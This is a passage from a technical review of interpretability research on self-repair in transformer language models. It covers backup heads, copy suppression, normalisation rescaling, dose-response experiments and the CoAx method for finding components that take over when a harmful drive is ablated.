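Because a whole layer is a large part of a network to remove and factual statements are a narrow kind of text, Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on the general text that language models learn from. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, and a million tokens from The Pile, the model's training dataset. For each head, they used resample ablation and compared the average change in the correct token's logit with the head's average direct effect.

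If nothing compensated, ablating a head would lower the logit by exactly the head's direct effect. For many heads in Pythia-1B, including some in the last layer, the drop was smaller. No attention or MLP layer comes after the last-layer heads, so at least some of the restoration there must come from the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda also tested other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Many heads in the later layers of each model showed self-repair, although the amount varied from head to head.

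On average the repair was only partial, so ablating a head still caused a small but noticeable loss. The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads from Pythia-410M over 5,000 tokens each. For two of them, later components compensated on average, but on single tokens the restored amount could be far smaller or far larger than the head's contribution. Where it was larger, removing the head improved the prediction. Another head had a substantial direct effect, but this did not predict how much the logit changed when they ablated it. They conclude that no simple rule, such as a fixed 70% restoration in late layers, can describe the data.

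These four heads were chosen by hand, so the plots show that such variation occurs, but not how common it is. The averages across heads and models are better evidence that compensation is widespread. They also apply to ordinary text, so compensation is probably not limited to artificial tasks.

Rushing and Nanda think that partial repair harms circuit research less than one might fear, because a circuit search only has to sort components into important and unimportant. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even if compensation hides a good part of their effect. Rushing and Nanda add that repair can be complete on some narrow kinds of text, where a search could misclassify a component.

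A researcher trying to remove a behaviour needs to know how much of it remains after an ablation, and on which prompts. Suppose later components restore 50% of a drive on average. They might restore half of it on every prompt, or restore it to full strength on half of the prompts and not at all on the others. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, and repair varied considerably between tokens, so a researcher should also report the prompts with the most restoration.

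### Measurements on newer models

Work from 2026 has found signs of compensation in more models and in other tasks, although much of it measures something slightly different. Gong and colleagues studied induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next, in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, they enlarged a circuit built around the main induction heads by adding the heads whose ablation mattered more once those main heads were gone. In all eight models, the enlarged circuit came closer to the full model's behaviour than one enlarged with random heads. It did better than one enlarged with the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. These results suggest that similar backup arrangements exist well beyond GPT-2, but they do not include a share restored to compare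 with the 70% or the 89%.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablates the five strongest induction heads together in each of several models. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' ability to exploit repetition. The smallest losses were in GPT-2 large (3.6%) and GPT-2 medium (4.7%), which the paper describes as extreme cases of compensation. Rushing and Nanda had reported the opposite impression, that induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, but they called this anecdotal.

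The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the five-head result gives only a total effect, with no direct effect to compare it with. GPT-2 large has 720 heads, and the paper assigns 184 of them to the group associated with induction. Many of these may contribute all the time, in which case removing five would have little effect even if the others didn't change their behavior. That would be redundancy without self-repair, and distinguishing the two requires measuring the remaining heads before and after the ablation. In either case, ablating the five most obvious heads is not enough to remove the ability.

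*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares models from the Pythia, OPT and Llama families before and after ablation. It calculates what the output would be if no later component responded to the ablation, and counts the difference between that and the measured output as repair. Repair appears in all three families, but the experiments removed contributions of different sizes from each model, so the results can't be used to rank the families by how much they repair.

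The paper's most informative experiment removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. Backups contributed more as the remaining retrieval heads contributed less. Heads that had been suppressing the copied token also suppressed it less, and by the tenth removal they had almost stopped. This second form of compensation is limited by how much suppression there was to remove. Further removals might therefore do more damage than the early ones, and a researcher who gave up after a few ablations with little effect could be stopping too soon.

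*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which studies four instruction-tuned models and the GPT-2 circuit, argues that measurements of direct effects become less reliable the further a component is from the output, and that this is why every compensating component found so far lies in the late layers. If so, the founding studies could have missed cases where an early component restores an intermediate result and later layers proceed as usual. Their figures would still describe the net amount restored, but their account of where the restoration happens would be biased towards the end of the network.

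### From one token to a drive

These studies measured whether a model gives the right name, recalls a fact, continues a repeated sequence or predicts the next token of ordinary text. They show that a network can restore most of a removed component's contribution, but none of them ablated a learned drive, and their percentages do not carry over to a disposition that affects whole conversations. A drive might have more backups than name copying if many situations in training reinforced it, or fewer if a short round of fine-tuning produced it.

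The measurements would also need some adaptation to study a drive. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects, rather than other measures of what a head does, a strong limitation of their work. This limitation is likely to matter for a drive, because some of its components may write only at earlier tokens and so have no direct effect.

One workable substitute would be to write a harmful and a harmless answer to each prompt in advance, and measure the relative probability the model assigns to them before and after the ablation. Because the text is fixed, the two runs can be compared token by token. This would not show what the ablated model generates on its own, which could be harmful even if the model assigns a higher probability to the prepared harmless answer.

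The freezing test that Gong and colleagues used on the backup name movers could be extended to answers the model generates freely. A researcher would ablate the suspected component and count the harmful answers, then repeat the ablation with the suspected backups frozen and count again. If the harmful answers became rarer only with the backups frozen, the backups had been restoring the drive. The frozen values have to come from an intact model reading the same text, so the researcher would run an intact copy alongside the ablated one and feed it each new token. The test can detect compensation only by the components the researcher freezes.

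## What does the compensating

A component's total effect can be smaller than its direct effect even when the network has no second way of producing the behaviour. Suppose component A adds 5 units to the logit difference in favour of a harmful answer, and a later component reads A's output and writes −2, so the logit difference is 3. If a researcher deletes A, the later component has nothing to counteract and writes 0, so the logit difference falls to 0. The direct effect of the deletion is a loss of 5 and the total effect is a loss of 3, which counts as a self-repair of 2 even though the drive is gone and nothing else needs to be removed.

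Now suppose the later component is a backup that writes 0 while A is present and 2 once A is gone. Deleting A lowers the output from 5 to 2. The direct effect is again 5, the total effect is 3 and the self-repair is 2. Because 2 units of the drive remain, the researcher has to delete the backup as well.

A component that behaves like the one in the first example is a counterweight. The table gives the output in both examples after each possible cut.

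| Later component | Nothing cut | Only A cut | Only the later component cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Backup | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Mistaking a counterweight for a backup can lead a researcher to strengthen the drive, because cutting the counterweight alone raises the drive from 3 to 5. If the researcher has only weakened A to half strength, the counterweight writes −1 and the output is 1.5, so cutting the counterweight raises the output to 2.5.

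McGrath and colleagues draw this distinction with a toy model in which one component writes x, normally equal to the input u, a later one writes f, and the output is the sum of the two. In what they call erasure, f is always −x, so the output is always 0. In self-repair, f is 0 while x equals u and becomes u if anything disturbs x, so the output is always u. Setting x to 0 changes the output in neither case, so an ablation would not distinguish a signal that never reaches the output from one that always does.

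### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Some of the restoration involves no component at all. If an ablation makes the residual stream smaller, the divisor in the final layer normalisation shrinks too, and everything still in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head with no attention or MLP layer after it. With S the divisor in the intact run and S′ the divisor after the ablation:

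change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, one head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. With the divisor unchanged, the logit would have fallen by 0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor restores 0.19, or 38% of the loss. The effect can be this large because the percentage applies to the whole logit, which is usually much bigger than one head's share.

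Ablation tends to shrink the residual stream because components often write in similar directions. Removing a vector that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the total, and a replacement from an unrelated text is unlikely to point that way. Rushing and Nanda tested this on the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the model's last layer, where only normalisation could compensate, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

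Rushing and Nanda attribute "possibly 30%" of the repair of direct effects to normalisation, but they treat this figure as a sign that normalisation matters rather than as a measurement of its size. For each token, they divided the amount that normalisation restored by the head's direct effect, not by the total amount of self-repair, and limited the result to between 0 and 100%. Normalisation restored more than the head had contributed on many tokens, so they concede that the figure might partly mean that normalisation outweighs the head's direct effect in 30% of cases.

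For removing a drive, the exact share matters less than how the final rescaling works, which is by multiplying every logit by the same positive number. Rescaling can enlarge a preference for harmful answers that other components still produce, but it cannot create one. If A was the only source of the preference, the logit difference after the ablation is zero and rescaling leaves it at zero. Normalisation therefore never makes another ablation necessary. It does distort the measurement, and Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its value in the intact model.

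### Heads that suppress copying

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit lower the logit of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, across the full range of the model's training text. They found that the head's main role is to lower a token's logit when earlier layers predict that token and it already appears in the context.

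The suppression is useful because earlier heads copy too readily. A recent word is a reasonable guess for the next word, but a model that always made this guess would be overconfident. McDougall and colleagues found that the suppression makes the model's probabilities better calibrated overall, and their account explains 76.9% of the head's impact.

Copy suppression leads to self-repair without any additional mechanism. When a researcher ablates the copying head, the earlier layers no longer predict the token, so the suppressing head has nothing to suppress. Its negative contribution disappears along with the copying head's positive one, and the output falls by less than the copying head had contributed. This is the counterweight from the opening example. McDougall and colleagues calculate that copy suppression explains 39% of self-repair in a narrow task, and conclude that other mechanisms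 account for the rest.

### Late layers that erase

The late MLP layers of Chinchilla 7B do something similar on a larger scale, suppressing the favoured token less after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues found that the balance between this reduced suppression and the Hydra effect changes with depth. After ablations in early layers, later attention layers accounted for considerably more of the response. By layer 22 of 32, the MLP response was the more predictable part. A late ablation is therefore more likely to reduce suppression by the MLP layers, while an earlier one may cause later attention layers to compensate for what was removed.

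Rushing and Nanda traced the erasing to individual neurons. In their example, an early component contributes x to a logit and a later neuron contributes −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Deleting the early component also removes the neuron's contribution, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the measured repair is 0.7x. This happens only if the neuron responds to the early component. If a third component drove both, the neuron would still contribute −0.7x after the deletion, the logit would fall by the full x, and the measured repair would be zero.

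To look for such neurons, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, on each token, picked out the neuron that restored the most of the head's effect. In the intact run, that neuron usually pushed against the correct token, and it did so less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole often strongly supported the correct token, so the erasing didn't show in the layer's total effect. A few neurons can restore a good deal of what is lost. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

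The neurons that compensate differ from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda found that no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They also suspect that about 40% of the last MLP layer's neurons change a little after an ablation, in ways that largely cancel out. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron had typically opposed the correct token before the ablation, so the neurons ranked below it must have restored the logit in some other way. Erasure therefore explains part of the layer's response, and the rest remains unclear.

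### What sets off a backup

In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers as a group already supported the right name in the intact model, and removing the main name movers made that support about three times as strong. Reduced opposition therefore cannot explain how these heads compensate. Something must limit their support while the main heads are working.

Rushing and Nanda propose the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. Under this hypothesis, an early component writes a signal that a name needs to be moved. The first head able to move the name does so and also marks the job as done. If that head is missing, the signal remains without the mark, so a later head with the same ability moves the name.

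They give two pieces of evidence. When they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backups began moving names, which suggests that both respond to the same signal. They also found heads that respond to their own output. When they added a copy of one GPT-2 medium head's output to the stream it reads, the head's contribution fell in proportion to the amount added. One would expect this if a head's output includes a signal that its task is done.

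Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative and list evidence against it. They write that induction heads do not seem to have backups, and that some circuits have steps that do not repeat across layers. But if a drive did work this way, removing its heads one at a time would be inefficient, because each removal would leave the early signal in place for the next head. Removing that signal should stop the main heads and the backups together.

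### The dose axis

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes a single explanation for all of this. It argues that what looks like a response to damage is a fixed coupling between components that also operates in the intact model. An ordinary ablation cannot test this claim because it only compares the model with and without the component. A compensating component that switches on once the signal is lost could give the same two readings as one that responds in proportion to the signal. The paper therefore varies the signal by degrees.

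In the experiments, a model reads a statement and answers "True" or "False". Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. In each of four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), one or two "core" neurons account for much of the answer. Replacing their activations with those from the partner statement removes between 52.7% and 56.6% of the model's preference for the right answer.

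Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, and m the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner. The experimenter sets the activation to

m + λ(a − m)

and calls λ the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint, which carries no information about whether the statement is true, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value, which favours the wrong answer.

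Every standard ablation corresponds to some dose λ, but the researcher does not choose it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false partner, so that m is 2. Zero ablation on the true statement gives λ = −1, which inverts the signal instead of deleting it. On the false statement it gives λ = 1 and changes nothing. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the reference set contains as many true statements as false ones, but the dose still varies between pairs. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, mean-ablating one of the main name movers gave doses outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of the prompt pairs.

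With the core at a given dose, the next step is to measure what a later unit contributes. The experimenter swaps that unit's activation for the one it would have on the partner statement and records how far the preference for the right answer falls. This contribution, E, is positive if the unit supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the paper finds that E follows a line:

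E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. The paper calls a unit with a negative γ a counterweight, because its support for the right answer rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

One neuron in Qwen has an own value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. The line predicts a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model and −0.63 at full inversion, and the measured values are about −2.9 and −0.5. The neuron contributes against the right answer throughout, but much less once the core's signal is gone.

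### How well the law holds

The paper tested 81 units that the core could influence, most of them single MLP neurons. For 68 of them, γ differed reliably from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The paper selected units whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays does not describe the models in general.

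The lines are based on three doses (1, 0 and −1), so the paper also tested the half doses between them as a check. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at those half doses, depending on the model. Two other results suggest that the coupling is not just an artifact of the experiment. The base models, before instruction tuning, showed the same response. γ also tended to be larger in magnitude for units whose input weights aligned with the vector the core writes, although this alignment predicted a unit's effect in the intact model about equally well.

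These checks show that the response is smooth, which is evidence against a component that stays inactive until a threshold and then switches on. They do not establish that the response is linear, because a quadratic curve and interpolation between neighbouring measurements both predicted the half doses considerably better than a straight line did, though the curvature was slight. Beyond λ = −1 the response levels off and a straight line no longer fits.

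The paper also tested whether normalisation could account for the changes. For three prominent neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, it explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and in half of the comparisons it would have pushed the contribution the wrong way. Normalisation applies a positive multiplier, which cannot turn opposition into support, yet all three neurons made that switch at large enough doses. The 4.5% is compatible with the 30% in Rushing and Nanda because the two experiments used different interventions. Swapping in the partner's activation deletes nothing, so the stream need not shrink, whereas ordinary ablation usually shrinks it. The paper acknowledges that normalisation matters for ablation by deletion and does not extend the 4.5% to that case.

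These results all come from one True/False task, measured at the single token where the model gives its verdict. The paper leaves open whether the law holds for other tasks, especially ones in which the model writes at length. Longer writing is the case that matters for a drive, which appears over whole answers and has no obvious partner prompt to define the dose.

### Why a negative slope does not rule out a backup

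The account also appears to hold in GPT-2 small, the network where researchers first noticed self-repair. The paper tested it on the model's indirect object circuit, using two of the main name movers as the core. Ten of the circuit's other heads are in later layers and so can respond. Seven of these follow the law, all as counterweights. The paper concludes that the backup reported in this circuit was the release of a coupling already active in the intact model.

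But "counterweight" here means only that γ is negative. A backup has a negative slope by definition, since it contributes more as the main component contributes less. The backup in the opening example, which goes from 0 to 2, would count as a counterweight if it responded gradually. Wang and colleagues had classed five of the seven counterweights as backup name movers. The copy-suppressing head has the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest is −0.13.

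In the paper's test, the contributions of those five backup name movers rose steadily as the core's signal weakened. A gradual response could therefore come from either opposition that relaxes or a second pathway that takes over.

The value of "own" is more informative for someone removing a drive, because it gives a unit's contribution once the core's signal is gone. A positive value means that some support for the behaviour survives by another route. There is no reason to cut a unit whose value is zero or negative, such as the Qwen neuron at −1.79, because it does not support the behaviour at that point. A neuron in Mistral has an own value of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093, so by its line it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 once the core is neutral. The paper lists it among the counterweights, but it has the profile of a small backup.

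A unit's role can also change with the size of the intervention. One Gemma neuron opposes the right answer in the intact model and, according to its fitted line, still does at λ = 0. At full inversion it supports the right answer, restoring 17% of the lost preference on true statements and 25% on false ones. A developer who pushes a drive's activation past neutral to the opposite value could therefore trigger compensation from components that would not compensate if the drive were simply removed.

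### Layers that correct their neighbours

If counterweights are always present in networks, components should oppose each other even without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* by comparing the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. They averaged the cosine similarity between each pair of layers' vectors over about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

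In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to oppose the output of the layer just before it, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two neighbouring layers added vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 would mean the later layer cancelled a fifth of what the earlier one added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

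Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution, and the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, much as the dose law would predict. The pattern comes from training, not from the architecture alone, since it was absent from OLMo 7B at 5% of pretraining. It had appeared by 21% and strengthened after that. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and that the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

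In such a network, ablating a layer should also remove the next layer's correction of it. The total effect would then be smaller than the layer's own contribution, even if no other component acted as a backup. How much this adds to measured self-repair is unknown, because the similarities compare whole vectors rather than their effect on any particular answer.

It cannot explain the original cases of self-repair, however. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, and GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, along with Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be absent because of dropout, which is part of both GPT-2's and Phi-3's design. Two families are too few to separate the effect of dropout from the effects of other differences between these models and the rest.

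### One mechanism or several

Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair does have a single mechanism, a gain already present before any ablation.

Part of this dispute is about the word "repair". The 2026 paper is right that an ablation adds nothing to the network. The weights stay the same, and every later component still computes the same function, but on a changed input. Rushing and Nanda had already moved toward this view. They write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, but came to think that many cases might be side effects of pushing a network into states that never occur in normal use.

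The law describes the shape of a response, not what produces it. Almost any component that reacts smoothly to an earlier signal will respond roughly linearly over a limited range, so a copy-suppressing head, an erasing neuron and a backup name mover could all fit E = own + γλ while doing different things. The paper leaves open whether its units respond because their inputs have changed or because the signal now takes another route through later components.

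*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* offers the most direct evidence that the processes differ. The paper compared two ways of removing the contribution of retrieval heads in Pythia-410M. One was to ablate the heads completely. The other was to cut only their direct connection to selected later heads, leaving their output available to the rest of the network. Cutting the direct connection made the copy-suppressing heads suppress less but had no effect on the selected backup heads, which contributed more only after the full ablation. The suppressors therefore respond to the retrieval heads' output itself, while the backups depend on changes that reach them by some other path.

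This result comes from one model and a chosen set of heads, but it fits the earlier findings better than a single mechanism does. McDougall and colleagues could explain only 39% of self-repair by copy suppression, and normalisation, which is not a component and has no γ of its own, accounts for some of the repair after ordinary ablations. The counterweight account is most convincing as a reason not to treat every gap between direct and total effect as evidence of a backup. Some of that gap comes from components that were opposing the ablated one and now have nothing to oppose. The rest can be a working second pathway. To tell which it is, a researcher has to check whether any of the drive remains after the ablation and which components still supply it.

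## Finding the components that take over

If some of a drive survives an ablation, the researcher can look for the components that now supply it by repeating the measurements with the first component gone. The search has five steps:

1. Choose a primary set, meaning the components that seem to carry the drive in the intact model.
2. Ablate every other component by itself and record how much the output changes.
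3. Ablate the primary set, keep it ablated, and measure every other component again.
4. Rank the components by how much their effect has grown.
5. Add the leaders to the primary set and repeat from step 3 until no effect grows.

In the two-head example, the primary set is head A. Ablating head B has no effect while A is present but reduces the drive by 2.4 units once A is ablated, so B's effect has grown by 2.4 units. Ablating an irrelevant head has no effect in either case. The researcher adds B to the set and runs a second round. No drive is left and no other component's effect has grown, so the researcher stops.

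Ranking components by how much their effect grows also excludes simple counterweights. If a counterweight writes −2 only while the component it opposes is present, cutting it changes the output by 2 units before that component is removed and by nothing afterwards, so its effect shrinks.

### The score

Gong and colleagues turned steps 1 to 4 into a score called conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. For a candidate component u and a primary set S:

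CoAx(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

The effect is the change in every token's logit, not just in a chosen pair. Its size is a weighted variance:

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift that all logits share, which does not change the probabilities. The result is averaged over prompts.

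Suppose the model in the two-head example could produce only two tokens. A lead of 3 units gives the harmful token a probability of 95.3%. After A is ablated, ablating B reduces the lead by 2.4 units. The size of this effect is 0.953 × 0.047 × 2.4² ≈ 0.26. B's effect had size 0 before A was ablated, so B's score is 0.26.

The score covers the whole vocabulary, so the researcher does not have to specify which answer counts as the behaviour. This is useful for a drive, which has no single right token, but it means the score also includes effects unrelated to the drive. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, the difference between the two names accounted for less than 1% of the size of each documented backup's effect. A high score is therefore a reason to test whether a component supports the drive, but not evidence that it does.

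The score also ignores the sign of an effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured a backup name mover whose ablation raised the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.24 after the name movers were removed. The head had switched from reducing the model's preference for the correct name to increasing it, but its effect was smaller, so a score based on size alone could rank it low. Someone removing a drive should also record the signed effect.

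### A backup that looks irrelevant

To prove that a dormant backup can look just like an irrelevant component in the intact model, as mentioned earlier, Gong and colleagues construct a network in which a certain output has strength

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is not, and b is the activation of a backup. A second component, n, is also active, but nothing downstream reads it. Both activations are 1 in the intact model.

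When q = 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b, which is 1 − q, is zero. The same is true of n. Any score calculated from a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect therefore gives the backup and n the same value. Once the primary set has been ablated, q is 0 and the output equals b, so ablating the backup as well reduces the output to 0, while ablating n still changes nothing.

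The proof shows only that such a network is possible, and real backups may be less well hidden. It also doesn't consider relations between components. A head that tends to be active whenever the main heads are active might be doing the same job, and researchers can look for such heads without ablating anything.

### Interactions of every order

The growth in a component's effect has an exact meaning in terms of the interactions defined earlier. With a primary set of two heads, A₁ and A₂, the change in u's effect is

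I(u, A₁) + I(u, A₂) + I(u, A₁, A₂)

The derivation starts with the effect of removing A₁, A₂ and u together, which is the sum of all their single effects and interactions. Subtracting the effect of removing A₁ and A₂ together leaves only the terms that involve u. Subtracting u's own effect in the intact model then leaves the three interactions above. For a larger primary set, the remaining sum includes every interaction between u and any members of the set. These interactions add as vectors of logit changes, so they can partly cancel.

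Measuring the total directly saves work and finds backups that a search over pairs would miss. In the earlier example, any one of three interchangeable heads can supply all 3 units of a drive. If the primary set contains two of them, the third has no effect before those two are removed and an effect of 3 afterwards, which comes entirely from the three-way interaction.

But the search fails if the primary set contains only one of the three. Ablating either of the other two alone has no effect, because the remaining one compensates. Both therefore have a growth of zero, and the search ends in its first round with the drive at full strength. The sum includes interactions between a candidate and the primary set, but not those that appear only when a second candidate is also removed.

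### Results on the indirect object circuit

Gong and colleagues gave CoAx the three main name movers as the primary set and used it to rank GPT-2 small's other 141 heads, which include the eight documented backups. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is 0.5 for random guessing. CoAx scored 0.941. The best standard method applied to the intact model, a gradient method, scored 0.665. A matched control that ranked heads by the size of their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, scored 0.758, so much of CoAx's improvement comes from the subtraction.

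The ranking depended on which heads they removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and total change to the output. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40, so similarly severe damage elsewhere doesn't reveal the same backup heads.

Despite its score of 0.941, CoAx included only four of the eight documented backups in its top eight heads and about six in its top 20. Removing the top eight would therefore leave half of the known backups in place. Dividing the later effect by the earlier one, instead of subtracting, put all eight in the top 20, though a ratio becomes unstable when the earlier effect is close to zero.

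Some of the other heads in the top eight probably compensate too. With the name movers ablated, freezing CoAx's eight heads at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads fill a gap in the known circuit. They compared how strongly the circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers, and called the difference incompleteness. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 with CoAx's top eight heads added, and 0.50 with random heads added instead. But adding the matched control's top eight, which included only one documented backup, reduced it to 0.18, so low incompleteness is not proof that a method has found the right heads.

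A stricter test cut the name movers together with either the selected heads or the documented backups, then compared the resulting logit differences. On average, the two results were 0.99 apart when CoAx selected the heads and 1.24 apart when they were chosen at random, a modest advantage for CoAx.

Co-activation, which the proof leaves out, identified the documented backups almost as well as CoAx did. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers gave a ROC-AUC of 0.93. But ablating the top eight heads in this ranking, which gave a value of 1.79, reproduced the effect of ablating the documented backups less well than ablating random heads did.

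### Other mechanisms and models

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues compared CoAx with the freezing test. They ablated four kinds of primary set, each on three types of prompt, then froze the remaining heads one at a time to measure how much of the behaviour each had been restoring. The rank correlation between CoAx and this measure was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. Outside the original benchmark, CoAx is a weak guide to which heads compensate most.

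In the eight models outside the GPT-2 family, they ablated the four strongest induction heads and ten more selected by CoAx. This reduced the models' ability to continue repeated sequences 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as ablating the same four with ten random heads. Standard methods sometimes did better. In three of the eight models, ablating the heads selected by ordinary single ablation did more damage than ablating CoAx's, and averaged over model families, the best gradient method was slightly ahead of CoAx, at 6.9 to 6.7.

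Total damage also counts heads that contribute all the time, so measuring it is different from finding backups. Both backups and constant contributors matter when removing a drive, so it makes sense to test the top candidates from an intact-model ranking as well as those from CoAx.

### What the alternatives cost and miss

The table compares ways of searching GPT-2 small. "Runs" are passes through the model over the whole set of prompts. The ROC-AUC figures come from Gong and colleagues.

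| Search | Runs | ROC-AUC | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate each head in the intact model | 141 | 0.603 | Dormant backups |
| Gradient estimate in the intact model | 1–12 forward, as many backward | 0.650–0.665 | Dormant backups |
| Gradient estimate before and after removal | About twice as many | 0.911–0.938 | Effects that a straight-line estimate gets wrong |
| Pair each candidate with each primary head | 567 | 0.927 | Interactions among three or more heads |
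| CoAx | 283 | 0.941 | Candidates that cover for each other |
| Ablate all 144 heads singly and in pairs | 10,440 | Not tested | Interactions among three or more heads |
| Sampled Shapley values | 144 per order of removal | Not tested | Which combinations matter |

CoAx needs two runs for each candidate and one with only the primary set removed, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of candidates. On one GPU and 48 prompts, it took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Later rounds take about half as long, because the researcher can reuse the intact measurements. A model the size of Llama 3.1 8B can have more than 350,000 neurons, and testing each one at the same speed would take about a day and a half.

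Gradient estimates are the obvious substitute at that scale, since one backward pass covers every component. Their poor performance in the intact model is largely due to timing. When Gong and colleagues took the same estimates before and after removing the name movers, the difference identified the backups almost as well as CoAx did. A researcher could use this difference to screen the neurons and then ablate only the highest-scoring ones. But computing the gradients requires a number that represents the drive, such as the relative probability of a harmful answer written in advance.

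Testing all pairs avoids the need to choose a primary set. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) maps all 45 pairs among ten heads of the indirect object circuit. Three of the ten have almost no effect alone but contribute in pairs, and two of those three are main name movers. The strongest substitution is between two kinds of head that detect the repeated name earlier in the circuit. A search that removes only the name movers is not designed to find that pair, because it looks for substitutes for the name movers.

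Results from ablating components in pairs or larger groups are easy to misread because researchers use "redundancy" in two ways. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablates pairs and triplets of features in a model of biological cells. It uses "redundancy" to mean that the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which it finds increasingly so for triplets. The word can also mean that one component backs up another, which makes the joint effect larger than the sum. A smaller joint effect is typical of components that depend on each other, as in an AND gate or a chain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a smaller joint effect in all 36 pairs they tested, each made up of a head that detects the repeated name and a head that uses that information.

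Shapley values, which average over orders of removal, would give each of the three interchangeable heads some credit, whereas CoAx finds nothing when it starts from one head. But they require many runs, and 100 random orders of removal in GPT-2 small would take 14,400. The average also gives little credit to a backup that matters only in a few combinations, and it doesn't show which combinations those are.

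Only a search over every combination of components could guarantee finding every backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider that intractable for current models, so any practical search could miss one.

### When to stop

Gong and colleagues tested single rounds of the search and mention repeating it with a larger primary set, but they don't give a stopping rule. Among hundreds of components, a few effects will always appear to grow by chance, so "until no effect grows" is too vague. A reasonable rule is to stop when no effect grows by more than the largest increase seen after removing random sets that match the primary set in size and in the damage their removal causes.

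Once no component exceeds the threshold, the researcher has to check whether any of the drive remains. If it is gone, the search is finished for the prompts tested. If some of it remains, there are at least two likely reasons.

Other components may support the drive all the time. Their effect doesn't grow after the removal, so CoAx gives them a score of about zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, of the four backup name movers that behave most like the main ones, three each mattered about as much with the main name movers present as without them. Ranking components by how much they support the drive after the removal, regardless of growth, solves this problem.

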